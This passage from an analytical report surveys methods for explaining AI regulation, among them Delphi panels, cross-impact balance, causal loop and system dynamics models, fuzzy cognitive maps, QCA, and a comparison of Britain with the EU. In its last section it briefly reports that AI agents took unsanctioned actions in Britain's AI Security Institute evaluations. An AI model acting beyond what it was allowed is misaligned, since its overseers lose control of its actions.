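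In the first round, 81 per cent thought it likely or very likely that, over the next ten years, AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up. Although 86 per cent considered strong global AI governance by 2030 desirable, only about a quarter thought it likely. Ojanen and colleagues call this a desirability–probability gap and found a similar one for citizen participation in AI policy.

In the second round, the panel considered what would keep EU regulation effective as technology changes. Resources for enforcement came first, with 84 per cent calling them important. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision, came last with 50 per cent. The panel also thought a technology-neutral definition of AI mattered less than enforcement resources. A useful hypothesis is that similar laws could have different effects because countries differ in the resources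 they give to enforcement, but the experts weren't asked why governments pass such laws.

The result on industry self-regulation depends more obviously on who answered. Eighty per cent disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on it, but each person accounts for about five percentage points, and a panel with more than one company employee might have answered differently. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's composition may have increased its faith in formal regulation.

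### Scoring how factors affect one another

Outsiders can find it hard to see why a workshop discards a combination as implausible. Cross-impact balance analysis makes the reasons explicit by scoring them. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) describes the method. Experts judge how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, usually from +3 (strongly promotes) to −3 (strongly hinders). An analyst then picks one state for every factor and adds up the scores.

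A combination is consistent if no factor has an alternative state with a higher total than the one assumed. Ties are allowed. In symbols, the condition is

Σᵢ C(zᵢ → zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ C(zᵢ → l), for every factor *j* and every possible state *l* of that factor.

Here zᵢ is the assumed state of factor *i*, and C(zᵢ → l) is the score for its influence on state *l*. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence one another's opinions. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 3^5 = 243 combinations, only two of which are consistent.

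A smaller example shows how the method applies to AI rules. Its three factors are capability (slow or fast progress), rivalry between states (low or high) and rules (light or strict). The scores are invented for illustration.

| Influence of | Towards fast capability | Towards high rivalry | Towards strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast capability | – | +2 | +2 |
| Slow capability | – | −1 | −1 |
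| High rivalry | +2 | – | −3 |
| Low rivalry | −1 | – | +2 |
| Strict rules | −1 | −1 | – |
| Light rules | +1 | +1 | – |

The opposite state always gets the negative of the score shown, because anything that promotes strict rules works against light ones. For example, high rivalry has a score of −3 towards strict rules and +3 towards light rules.

The combination of fast capability, high rivalry and light rules is consistent because each state scores higher than its alternative. Fast capability scores +3, with +2 from high rivalry and +1 from light rules. High rivalry also scores +3, with +2 from fast capability and +1 from light rules. Strict rules score −1, with +2 from fast capability and −3 from high rivalry, so light rules score +1.

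The next table repeats this for all eight combinations. A positive total supports the state named at the top of the column, a negative total supports its opposite, and zero is a tie.

| Combination | Fast capability | High rivalry | Strict rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, high, light | +3 | +3 | −1 | Consistent |
| Fast, high, strict | +1 | +1 | −1 | Rules should be light |
| Fast, low, light | 0 | +3 | +4 | Rivalry should be high, rules strict |
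| Fast, low, strict | −2 | +1 | +4 | Capability should be slow, rivalry high |
| Slow, high, light | +3 | 0 | −4 | Capability should be fast |
| Slow, high, strict | +1 | −2 | −4 | All three should change |
| Slow, low, light | 0 | 0 | +1 | Rules should be strict |
| Slow, low, strict | −2 | −2 | +1 | Consistent |

Only two futures remain: one with fast AI progress, high rivalry between states and light rules, and one with slow progress, low rivalry and strict rules. An official who saw only this result might conclude that strict rules can't last when rivalry is high.

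That conclusion depends on a single number. Suppose another expert thinks rivalry discourages strict rules only slightly, and scores its influence as −1 instead of −3. With fast capability and high rivalry, strict rules then score +2 − 1 = +1, so the consistent combination has strict rules instead of light ones. The combination of slow capability, low rivalry and strict rules remains consistent. If the two experts compromise on −2, strict and light rules tie under fast capability and high rivalry, and both combinations are consistent.

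Analysts can test this sensitivity by changing the scores at random. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, vary each score around the panel's estimate and repeat the analysis thousands of times. The standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, ranges from 0.2 for scores the panel is very confident about to 1.5 for those it is least confident about. In the example, the combination with light rules survives as long as the disputed score is −2 or lower. If only that score varies, following a normal distribution with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, the combination survives in about 75 per cent of runs.

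### What a consistent scenario can establish

Scenario methods can produce a systematic list of candidate drivers and show which combinations are consistent under stated assumptions, but they don't measure effects. The −3 in the example is a belief about how rivalry affects rules, and the calculation only works out what follows from it. A consistent combination may still be unlikely. The 75 per cent above is how often the result holds given a particular amount of doubt about one score, not the probability of light rules.

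Evidence about the score has to come from other sources. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, despite fast progress and intense rivalry with the United States. That combination would be ruled out under the original scores if China's rules count as strict. American policymakers have cited the rivalry as a reason both to loosen safety duties and to tighten export controls. A single factor that runs from "light" to "strict" can't represent both effects, so a careful analyst would split it into two factors before asking anyone for scores.

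Another limit, according to Abdelwahed and colleagues, is that cross-impact balance and morphological analysis produce end states but not the sequence of events that leads to them. The slow, low and strict combination could come about because strict rules slowed AI down, or because low rivalry made strict rules politically easier. These are very different explanations of regulation. Causal loop diagrams and fuzzy cognitive maps, by contrast, show the influences between factors as arrows.

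Abdelwahed and colleagues built Polyscene, software that generates sequences of events. They tested it on conflicts among six countries, starting from the situation on 1 January 2021. In its scenarios, five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war, and three of those wars had actually broken out by January 2026. This is a better test than most scenario sets get, but the researchers built the model after the wars had started, so hindsight may have influenced which kinds of event they included.

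The methods are better at showing experts what they disagree about. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) was drafted mainly by language models under human direction. It argues that decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theoretical models or values. The experts who chose −3 and −1 may agree on every fact but have different models of how governments respond to rivalry. The Policy Delphi distinguished values from expectations by asking about desirability and probability in separate questions. Knowing the kind of disagreement helps researchers decide whether to collect more evidence or leave the choice to politicians.

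### Choosing the panel, or simulating it

Because people supply the factors and scores, the choice of people can change the result. The Centre for Future Generations consulted 20 experts and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation, to keep commercial interests out. Several of the experts it names work for organisations that forecast advanced AI or study its risks, such as Epoch AI and the AI Futures Project. Such a panel is well placed to judge whether developers can keep AI systems under control, but may know less about how companies lobby. GO-Science included people from industry, who know more about what developers can do but may stand to gain or lose from the policies that follow.

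Even a well-chosen panel can make poor judgements. Abdelwahed and colleagues mention tunnel vision, in which experts concentrate on familiar futures, and anchoring, in which they keep later judgements close to the first assumption they hear. The evidence is mixed on whether scenario planning counters these biases, as it is supposed to. Ross and Ross add that a dominant participant can sway a group, and that organisers rarely record dissent.

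They propose a simulated panel as an alternative or supplement. One language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, plays five experts in fields such as policy, technology and public behaviour. Its instructions are to have the experts challenge one another and not agree too quickly. In a trial on Germany's energy transition, the simulated experts chose 15 factors with three states each and scored their influences. The analysis then ran 10,000 times. A second simulated panel, with ten characters representing groups such as industry and trade unions, chose a preferred path.

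The transcripts run to more than 250,000 words and record a reason for every score. Researchers can rerun the exercise in days when conditions change, and they can change the panel's membership to see whether the result changes. A small ministry that could never bring together 70 experts could still run this exercise.

The paper, which has not been peer-reviewed, doesn't compare the simulated scores with those of a human panel. Five characters played by one model are also unlikely to provide independent opinions. Averaging five experts' scores reduces the typical error by about 55 per cent if their errors are independent and similar in size (1/√5 is roughly 0.45), but it doesn't reduce an error they all share. Human experts with the same training who read the same reports have this problem too, though probably to a lesser degree.

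Rules on frontier AI would be a difficult subject for a simulated panel, because they would cover the companies that train the most capable models. A model's training could affect how it scores the influence of strict rules on progress, for example, and a reader of the transcript might not notice. Researchers could use a simulated panel more modestly, to find the few scores that determine the outcome, and then ask human experts with different interests to judge those scores. In the three-factor example, the experts would need to spend most of their time on the effect of rivalry on strict rules.

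## How do causal maps identify drivers, and what can they prove?

A causal map is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each showing which variable affects which and in what direction. Unlike a list of consistent futures, it shows how one factor leads to another. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) traces the technique to Robert Axelrod, who proposed it in the 1970s. He intended it to represent social scientists' knowledge and stakeholders' beliefs, so a map can accurately represent a belief that is wrong.

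### Arrows, signs and loops

In a causal loop diagram, every arrow has a sign. A plus means when the first variable rises, the second becomes higher than it would otherwise have been, and when the first falls, the second becomes lower. A minus means the second moves the opposite way. The signs show the direction of an effect, not whether it is good or bad, which students often find confusing, according to *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (2025). A mark across an arrow, usually two short lines, means the effect is delayed.

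Arrows that lead back to their starting point form a loop. If the loop has an even number of minus signs, or none, it is reinforcing, and a change leads to more change in the same direction. If the number is odd, the loop is balancing and counteracts the change. A thermostat creates a balancing loop, because a warmer room leads to less heating. A long delay can make such a loop overshoot, as when someone turns up the heat in a shower that is still cold and then gets scalded.

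Balancing loops can also work against a regulator. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (Paz, 2025) describes companies that respond to a rule by splitting a system into modules, so that no part crosses the threshold for stricter duties. The rule then changes how companies build the system but leaves much of the risk in place.

### A race with a slow brake

*Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (July 2026), by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, presents a causal loop diagram of why governments find it hard to return to restraint. Its central concept is "creative insecurity", a term from Mark Taylor's book *The Politics of Innovation* for a foreign military or economic threat that leads domestic rivals to cooperate and pay for national science and technology.

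| Loop | Arrows | Minus signs | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build Race | Insecurity → (+) industrial policy → (+) investment → (+) capability → (+) insecurity | 0 | Reinforcing |
| Sinking Floor | Insecurity → (−) willingness to accept binding commitments → (+) strength of agreements → (+) trust in international rules → (−) insecurity | 2 | Reinforcing |
| Lagging Brake | Visible harm → (+) public demand for oversight → (+) regulation → (−) harm | 1 | Balancing |

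The brake acts late because harms take time to surface. It is also weakened by lobbying, which grows with investment, and by the spread of capable models to thousands of companies, which regulators find harder to reach than a few developers. In Reddy's view, a focusing event such as Mythos can shorten the delay, and governments can respond sooner if they build the capacity to monitor AI.

The diagram's most useful idea is the arrow from investment to lobbying, because it connects two explanations that people usually offer separately, rivalry with China and company lobbying. If rivalry brings money into AI companies, and the companies spend some of it on opposing rules, then rivalry weakens regulation even when officials never mention China. This hypothesis can be tested, and California fits it poorly because the state has several of the richest developers and a binding law.

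The evidence for the Sinking Floor is weaker than Reddy suggests. The United States and Britain were the two governments that refused to sign the 2025 Paris summit's declaration, while China signed it. This does not match his claim that the two most capable states walked away from the summit. The EU's duties on general-purpose models also took effect on time, which fits poorly with his starting point that every major power chose innovation over safety.

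Reddy disclosed that he used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to brainstorm the diagram. A language model learns from what people have written, so its suggestions will tend to repeat links that commentators already draw. The arrows could still be right, but a match between the model's suggestions and the commentary is not independent evidence for them.

### Adding quantities

A causal loop diagram doesn't show which loop has the strongest effect. Researchers try to work this out with a system dynamics model, which gives the variables numbers. Its stocks are quantities that build up, such as AI capability, and its flows are the rates at which stocks change. A computer then calculates each stock over time.

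Four participants in the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built such a model of AI governance. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, which WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues published in June, divides it into three layers. Reality contains the technical and market forces behind AI development. These affect Perception, which covers present harms and expected future ones. Perception affects Response, where companies, activists and a worried public push for or against regulation. Regulation then limits growth in the Reality layer.

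Two of the model's pathways concern what drives rules. In the capture pathway, faster development makes the economy more dependent on AI. This dependence funds lobbying against a pause, which allows development to continue. Voluntary commitments strengthen this loop by making binding rules seem unnecessary. Companies also strengthen it when they redefine "safety" to mean minor problems. In the incident pathway, harm has to lead to public awareness, then grievance, then political pressure and finally a rule, with some loss and delay at each step. The modellers conclude that modest transparency laws could matter more than they appear to if they speed up the government's response to the next incident.

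A smaller model, also by the team, gives the clearest result. Capability feeds its own growth, and the gap between capability and the limits on it causes new limits to form. Growth levels off only if the gap turns into limits faster than capability accelerates. A simple pair of equations behaves this way. Let *C* be capability and *M* the limits on it:

rate of change of *C* = *a*(*C* − *M*)

rate of change of *M* = *k*(*C* − *M*)

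Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap changes at (*a* − *k*) times its own size. The gap shrinks if *k* is larger than *a* and grows if *k* is smaller. The table starts with a capability of 1, no limits, and *a* = 0.5 per year.

| Conversion rate *k* | Capability after 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23.4 | Grows ever faster |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | Grows by 0.5 a year |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | Levels off at 6 |
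| 1.0 | 2.0 | Levels off at 2 |

All four rows have the same arrows and signs, so their diagrams would be identical without numbers. Near the threshold, a small difference in *k* also changes the result sharply. Someone who estimated *k* at 0.6 when it was really 0.4 would expect a plateau and get runaway growth. Nobody has measured *k* for AI regulation or has a good unit for it.

This is why the larger model needs a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different parameters. The team had not done one, citing limits of time and tools, but called it the natural next step. It had also treated implausible outputs as a sign that the logic needed changing. That is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it means plausible outputs are no longer evidence for the model.

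The model makes two simplifications that matter when it is used to explain actual laws. It replaces individual accidents with a continuous "incident rate", so it can't show that the first bills came two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It also focuses on governance that limits capability, whereas most of the frontier rules in force require companies to assess, publish and report.

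### Two causes with the same result

Fuzzy cognitive maps are simpler to calculate. Each arrow from a factor *i* to a factor *j* has a weight *w* between −1 and 1 for the direction and strength of the influence. As Panda, Adigun and Kosko (2026) explain in *The Agentic Leash*, the next value of each factor is

Cⱼ(t + 1) = Φ(Σᵢ Cᵢ(t) wᵢⱼ)

The calculation multiplies each influence by its weight, adds the results, and uses the function Φ to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. Repeating this step may lead to a fixed point, where the values stop changing, or to a cycle of states that repeats forever.

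An invented example with three factors shows what such a map can and can't reveal. Public concern about AI is *P*, the stringency of the rules is *S*, and lobbying against them is *L*. To keep the arithmetic short, the example leaves out the squashing function and adds a constant level of concern:

*P* = 0.8 − 0.3*S*

*S* = *wP* − 0.6*L*

Strict rules slightly reduce people's concern, concern makes rules stricter with strength *w*, and lobbying makes rules weaker. The two arrows between concern and stringency form a balancing loop. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the fixed point, *S* = (0.8*w* − 0.6*L*) ÷ (1 + 0.3*w*).

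| Jurisdiction | Link from concern to law (*w*) | Lobbying (*L*) | Stringency (*S*) | Concern (*P*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive, little lobbying | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Responsive, heavy lobbying | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Unresponsive, little lobbying | 0.42 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

The bottom two rows have the same rules and the same public mood for different reasons. In one, companies are holding the rules back, while in the other, public concern has trouble becoming law, perhaps because a minority can block bills. An analyst who had only a survey and the statute could not tell the two cases apart. Mixtures of the two causes also fit, such as *w* = 0.66 with *L* = 0.5. Restoring the squashing function would not help, because it gives equal results for equal totals.

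The difference matters for reform because limits on lobbying could make the rules much stricter in the second jurisdiction but would do less in the third, where companies already lobby little. To choose between the explanations, researchers have to measure lobbying or the link separately, and spending figures are a poor measure of lobbying's effect.

### Maps that language models extract from texts

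Drawing these maps by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to automate it. Panda and colleagues give a language model instructions in three steps. The model lists the nouns in a text, keeps those that can rise or fall and that affect one another, and then checks every pair for verbs that indicate a causal link. For each arrow, it has to quote the supporting passage, which makes invented links easier to catch, and choose a weight based on the verb. The researchers found that without such instructions, models often confuse positive and negative links.

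Their test text was a 2023 newspaper article on AI by Henry Kissinger and two co-authors. Kosko had also based the first published fuzzy cognitive map on a Kissinger column, about peace in the Middle East. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted five factors and six arrows from one paragraph of the article, while a person found four factors and five arrows. Both maps settled into the same two-step cycle on the factors they shared. The map of the whole article had 15 factors and a four-step cycle in which the use of generative AI comes in waves, a prediction that isn't in the article.

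As that last result shows, the method is appealing because it can draw out what a set of claims implies when taken together. Its main danger is that the article never defended the resulting prediction, which depends on weights a model chose from the article's verbs. The model's reading was compared with only one person's, on one paragraph. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given the same article and instructions, found 20 factors. The researchers averaged the two models' maps into one with 24 factors, which settled into yet another cycle. *Causal Autoencoder-like Generation of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps with an LLM Agent* (2025), by the same team, tests whether a map can be recovered after being turned into text and back, but a map can pass this test perfectly and still be wrong about its subject.

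Benchmarks have the same limitation. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) tested how well models turn text into causal loop diagrams. The models that companies offer online passed between 75 and 89 per cent of its 53 tests. To pass, a model had to match an answer key for the variables in a passage and the direction and sign of each link. When a test capped the number of links, these models exceeded the cap a third of the time. None passed more than two of the three tests of harder causal reasoning. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect score would show only that a model had read the passage correctly.

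Extra arrows can change what a causal map implies. *InsightFlow* (2026), which maps mental health patients' accounts of their problems, found that where a clinician might draw a chain from A to B to C, the language model frequently added a shortcut from A to C. In AI policy, a chain from an accident through public concern to a new law implies that officials act because voters are worried, while a shortcut from the accident to the law implies that they would act anyway. Someone deciding whether to run a public campaign or brief a committee needs to know which is right.

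Language models also seem to judge the direction of a link better than its existence. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a model answered questions about benchmark networks whose true links are already known. It got the direction right 93.3 per cent of the time, but correctly judged whether a link existed only 66.4 per cent of the time. On one network, its judgments about existence were less accurate than chance. This weakness matters for studying what drives regulation, because hardly anyone doubts that lobbying would come before a weakened bill, but people do dispute whether it had an effect.

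The texts are also partisan. An accurate map of OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House would contain an arrow from state AI laws to China catching up. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* warns that even published articles may present a correlation as a cause. If ten commentators repeat a causal claim, a program that merges their texts may give the corresponding arrow a high weight even if none of them has tested the claim.

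Fitting the weights to data is better, though not a complete answer. In *LLM for the development of FCM*, Kafantaris (2026) used a language model to score 1,505 hotel reviews for how guests felt about staff, value, noise and other aspects, then trained a causal map to predict overall satisfaction from those scores. The map explained about 80 per cent of the variation in reviews not used in training. Kafantaris also compared the map's predictions with the hotels' star ratings, which neither the language model nor the map had used. The correlation was 0.81 among the 38 hotels with at least ten reviews.

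No map of AI regulation has passed a check like that, and there are far fewer frontier laws than hotel reviews. Even the hotel map shows prediction more than causation, since guests may praise the staff because they enjoyed their stay. Kafantaris also warns that the inputs can be wrong. An earlier, smaller model tested well even though it had mislabelled the reviews, and the error was found only when someone read them.

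### Do the numbers give false precision?

A common objection to all these models is that they make guesses look like measurements. A weight of 0.6 for lobbying seems more settled than the phrase "lobbying weakens rules", although the evidence for both may be the same. WillPetillo and colleagues reply that being specific made them more aware of their uncertainty. When they had to state their assumptions exactly enough to calculate with, they became uncomfortable with ones they had never questioned, and they found more things they knew they didn't know.

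System dynamics specialists have argued since the early 1980s about whether a causal diagram is enough without a quantified model, according to the System Dynamics Society's *Models, Maps, and Levels of Evidence*. In 2000 Geoff Coyle asked whether some situations are so uncertain that a quantified model can add nothing to a diagram. Homer and Oliva (2001), in *Maps and models in system dynamics*, answered that simulation nearly always adds value. Coyle (2001), in *Rejoinder to Homer and Oliva*, replied that they largely agreed and differed mainly over how often the benefit is worth having.

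Homer and Oliva are right that people can't reliably work out how several loops will behave by looking at their signs, as the four conversion rates above show. But the modellers' reply to the charge of false precision describes the discomfort of people who build a model, and a minister who sees only the final graph won't share that discomfort. Publishing a range of results instead of a single line would pass some of the discomfort on, which is another reason to do the sensitivity analysis.

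### Looking for clues in one case

Process tracing tests an arrow in a causal map by looking within a single case for clues that fit one explanation better than its rivals. BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* lists four kinds of test, which differ in how likely the clue would be if the explanation were true and if it were false. The percentages below are illustrative and assume the explanation has a 50% chance of being right before the test.

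| Test | Chance of the clue if true | Chance of the clue if false | Belief with the clue | Belief without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 99% | 5% |

A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to remain plausible, but passing proves little. The claim that DeepSeek's R1 led Trump to revoke Biden's executive order fails because R1 came out too late to have caused the revocation. The claim that Anthropic's letter led California's legislators to amend SB 1047 passes because the letter came first and asked for changes they then made.

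A smoking gun for the second claim would be a staff memo that attributes the amendments to the letter, or an amendment that repeats an odd phrase from it. Not finding one would hardly count against the claim, because legislative staff seldom record why they made a change. Doubly decisive evidence would settle the matter, but BetterEvaluation notes that it is rarely available. Rival explanations can also both be true. Legislators might have amended the bill because a company and several independent critics made the same objection, and one clue would then support both explanations. Evidence that lobbying changed California's bill also would not show whether lobbying weakened South Korea's law.

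### Comparing combinations of conditions

Researchers use qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) to find combinations of conditions that regularly occur with an outcome across a moderate number of cases. They first decide how far each case belongs to sets such as "wealthy" or "Democratic-leaning". The method suits maps of drivers because it allows for the possibility that different combinations can lead to the same result, and that some conditions matter only together.

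Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, applied the method to 385 AI bills in the 50 US states. Two combinations were associated with many bills: a Democratic-leaning electorate with a younger population, and high income with a Democratic governor. Low activity was associated with any one of three conditions: a Republican-leaning electorate, an older and poorer population, or an older population with a Republican governor. The researchers infer that the barrier is a lack of money and administrative capacity in some states and a dislike of regulation in others.

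Six states had both of the combinations of conditions that went with many bills: California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington. By late 2026, only the first three had frontier AI laws. In QCA, consistency is the share of cases with the conditions that also have the outcome, here three out of six, or 0.5. Coverage is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the conditions, here three out of three, or 1. So the conditions may help a state pass a frontier law, but they aren't enough.

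The study can't show what drives regulation, because it measures only the introduction of bills, which takes little effort. According to Brookings' *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, proposals to ban sexual images made without consent and child abuse material were the most common kind in 2025, but none had become law when the researchers checked. The study's results also contain an error, listing Virginia among states with a Republican governor in one place and a Democratic governor in another.

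Comparisons between countries have fewer cases. Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, used QCA on eight countries and found that wealthy ones with strong research tend to spread authority over AI among local governments and companies, while wealthy ones with weaker research tend to centralise it. Three conditions that can each be high or low make eight combinations, an average of one country for each, so reclassifying a single country could change the finding. Their outcome combines counts of national and local policies with measures such as the number of open AI models, so it doesn't measure how strict the rules are. Prabhakar and colleagues also compared eight jurisdictions, which they chose for variety, and they say the set isn't representative.

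### Statistical comparison

With more cases, researchers can estimate how much a driver changes the outcome on average while holding other measured differences constant. Parinandi and colleagues did this for state AI laws before ChatGPT, but only 27 had passed. Frontier laws are even rarer, which is one reason this method is difficult to apply to them.

Loops can make two factors correlate negatively even when one increases the other. In the invented example, the two responsive jurisdictions differ only in lobbying, yet the one with more public concern (0.74 against 0.66) has weaker rules (0.19 against 0.47). An analyst who plotted concern against stringency would conclude that concern weakens rules, although in the equations it strengthens them. The correlation is negative because weaker rules also increase concern.

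A sudden event can help, because it changes one variable from outside the loop. If an accident raises the constant in the equation for concern from 0.8 to 0.9 everywhere, stringency rises from 0.19 to 0.26 in the responsive jurisdiction with heavy lobbying, but only to 0.23 in the unresponsive one. The two looked identical before the accident, and the size of each response indicates how strongly concern affects law in each place.

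This works only if nothing else changes. If companies in the first jurisdiction respond to the accident by increasing lobbying from 0.80 to 0.87, stringency there also settles at 0.23 and the two jurisdictions look identical again. The super PACs of 2026 suggest that companies do respond this way. Researchers would therefore need to measure lobbying before and after the event, and wait long enough for the rules to change. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) notes that feedback from regulation is often delayed and indirect, which makes it hard to attribute.

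## Do shared drivers explain why countries' rules diverge?

If an accident alarms two governments equally but only one legislates, some difference between them must help explain why. The same applies to a new model, a lobbying argument or a fear of falling behind if it affects every country equally.

A shared driver can still contribute to a difference. Suppose the strictness of a jurisdiction's rules, *R*, equals the strength of a driver there, *D*, multiplied by the jurisdiction's sensitivity to it, *s*. If jurisdictions A and B face the same driver, the difference between their rules is

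*R*ᴬ − *R*ᴮ = (*s*ᴬ − *s*ᴮ)*D*

If two countries are equally sensitive to a shared driver, it creates no difference between their rules, however strong it is. If their sensitivities are 0.8 and 0.2, the difference is 0.6 when the driver's strength, *D*, is 1 and 1.2 when *D* is 2, so a stronger driver widens the gap. A shared driver can also change the outcome in only one country. For example, if an accident raises support for a bill from 45 to 55 per cent in two countries' legislatures, the bill passes in the one where half the votes are enough but still fails in the one where it needs 60 per cent.

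### Four explanations of divergence

| Explanation | What differs | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal exposure | How strongly the driver acts on each jurisdiction | Stricter rules where accidents have happened or officials know more about the dangers | A more exposed jurisdiction has no rule, while a less exposed one has |
| Different priorities | How governments rank aims such as safety and growth | A ranking measured before the rule predicts the rule | Governments with the same ranking adopt different rules |
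| Different mediating institutions | Who can propose, block and enforce rules | The same pressure and priorities lead to different rules | Jurisdictions with similar institutions adopt different rules |
| Copying or reacting | Which foreign rules a government imitates or avoids | Rules change after another jurisdiction's and share its wording or reject its approach | The rule, or the delay, came before the foreign change |

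Copying usually makes rules more alike, but rules can diverge when governments copy different regulatory models, or when one government defines its approach against another's. These explanations can also combine, and it may not be possible to tell from the rules alone which ones apply. In the invented causal map, for example, heavy lobbying and an unresponsive legislature each led to the same rules.

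### Do governments want the same things?

CERRE lists six aims of AI policy: preventing harm, protecting fundamental rights, promoting innovation, supporting national industry, managing AI's effects on work and society, and protecting national security and digital sovereignty. It says that all six are typically present in the jurisdictions it studies, but that governments rank them differently and can change their rankings over time.

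The claim that governments share these six aims explains little, since few governments would publicly reject any of them. It is also not quite true of China, because CERRE itself finds concern for fundamental rights and job losses "largely absent" from Chinese AI policy.

The claim about rankings could explain more, but CERRE infers the rankings from the policies. For example, it infers the EU's priorities from the AI Act's legal basis and from how many of its provisions concern harm and rights. It then treats the Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, as a sign that the EU now gives innovation more weight. This method is reasonable for describing where jurisdictions stand, which was CERRE's main aim, but it can't explain the Act, because one could infer a matching ranking from any law.

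To avoid this circularity, a researcher would have to measure the ranking before the rule existed, using something other than the rule. Government spending is one candidate, but it doesn't predict which of Britain and the EU passed a binding law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that Britain committed £100 million to its AI Safety Institute, far more than the EU or the United States gave their equivalents. By this measure, Britain cared more about safety than the EU did, yet the EU passed the law. A government may also pay for testing instead of imposing duties, so its spending may reflect its choice of method more than its priorities.

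Election manifestos are another candidate. Before the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party made economic growth the first of its "missions" and also promised binding rules for frontier developers. A researcher would have predicted either delay or a law, depending on whether they gave more weight to the growth mission or to the promise.

Past regulation of other risks, such as chemicals and genetically modified crops, would distinguish some countries but not Britain and the EU, because Britain shared the EU's laws on both until it left. The most direct method would be to ask legislators to choose between hypothetical bills before a real one existed. For example, one bill might reduce the risk of an accident but cost the country some investment. Lundgren and Tallberg used a similar method with the public in seven countries, but not with legislators. Legislators would have reason to give answers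 that make them look good, although anonymity would reduce this problem.

### Britain and the EU

Britain and the EU began with fairly similar approaches to AI. According to Ritchie and colleagues, Britain's 2017 industrial strategy and the EU's 2018 strategy both emphasised the economic benefits of AI, although the EU gave more weight to data protection and digital rights. In 2021, the year after Britain left the EU, a British minister presented "pro-innovation" digital regulation as an opportunity created by Brexit. In 2022 the government asked existing regulators to prefer guidance and voluntary measures for AI.

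When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the EU was already negotiating the AI Act, so the European Parliament could add duties for general-purpose AI to the draft. Britain would have had to start a new bill, and in March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government said that specific rules for foundation models would be "premature".

A British bill later seemed close. The table traces its history using the account by Ritchie and colleagues. The missed dates come from Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026), an opinion article that calls for legislation.

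| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sunak's government said that all jurisdictions would eventually want binding requirements for the most capable systems, but that Britain could wait |
| June 2024 | Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" building the most powerful models |
| July 2024 | Labour won the election and said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" |
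| End of 2024 | An expected draft bill did not appear |
| January 2025 | Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Britain would "test AI long before we regulate" |
| Late 2025 | An expected public consultation did not open |
| Spring 2026 | There was still no bill or consultation |

*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reported in December 2024 that the government was developing the promised bill. It also described a meeting of experts convened to advise on the bill. The experts argued for acting early because few countries had written such rules, so a well-designed British law could become a model for others. They also argued that the law would put the burden on international frontier companies rather than on Britain's start-ups, which mostly build on other companies' models.

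Andy Burnham has since replaced Starmer. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no progress on a government bill under him, and says the government rejected an AI kill switch. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It is a private member's bill, which means it was introduced without government backing, and such bills rarely become law.

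| | Britain | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Same commercial models; early access for government testers; smaller market | Same commercial models; larger market |
| Industry position | Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner | Mistral and other developers below the frontier |
| Alliances | US ally; ministers reportedly wanted to align with the Trump administration | Most members are US allies; the US has objected to EU digital rules |
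| Institutions | The government controls most parliamentary time; no AI bill when ChatGPT appeared | Commission, Parliament and Council share lawmaking; an AI bill since 2021 |
| Outcome | Voluntary testing, no frontier statute | Binding duties and fines |

Unequal exposure to the dangers does not explain the divergence well, because Britain is well placed to know them but was not among the first to legislate. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says Britain is the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Schwab and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs.

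Britain is more exposed to losing business. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government may have delayed legislation because it feared losing investment, especially from American companies that can easily move. They also warn that developers might leave the British market if its rules required more than developers already do. But South Korea has a smaller economy than Britain and legislated anyway, so a small market doesn't rule out a binding law.

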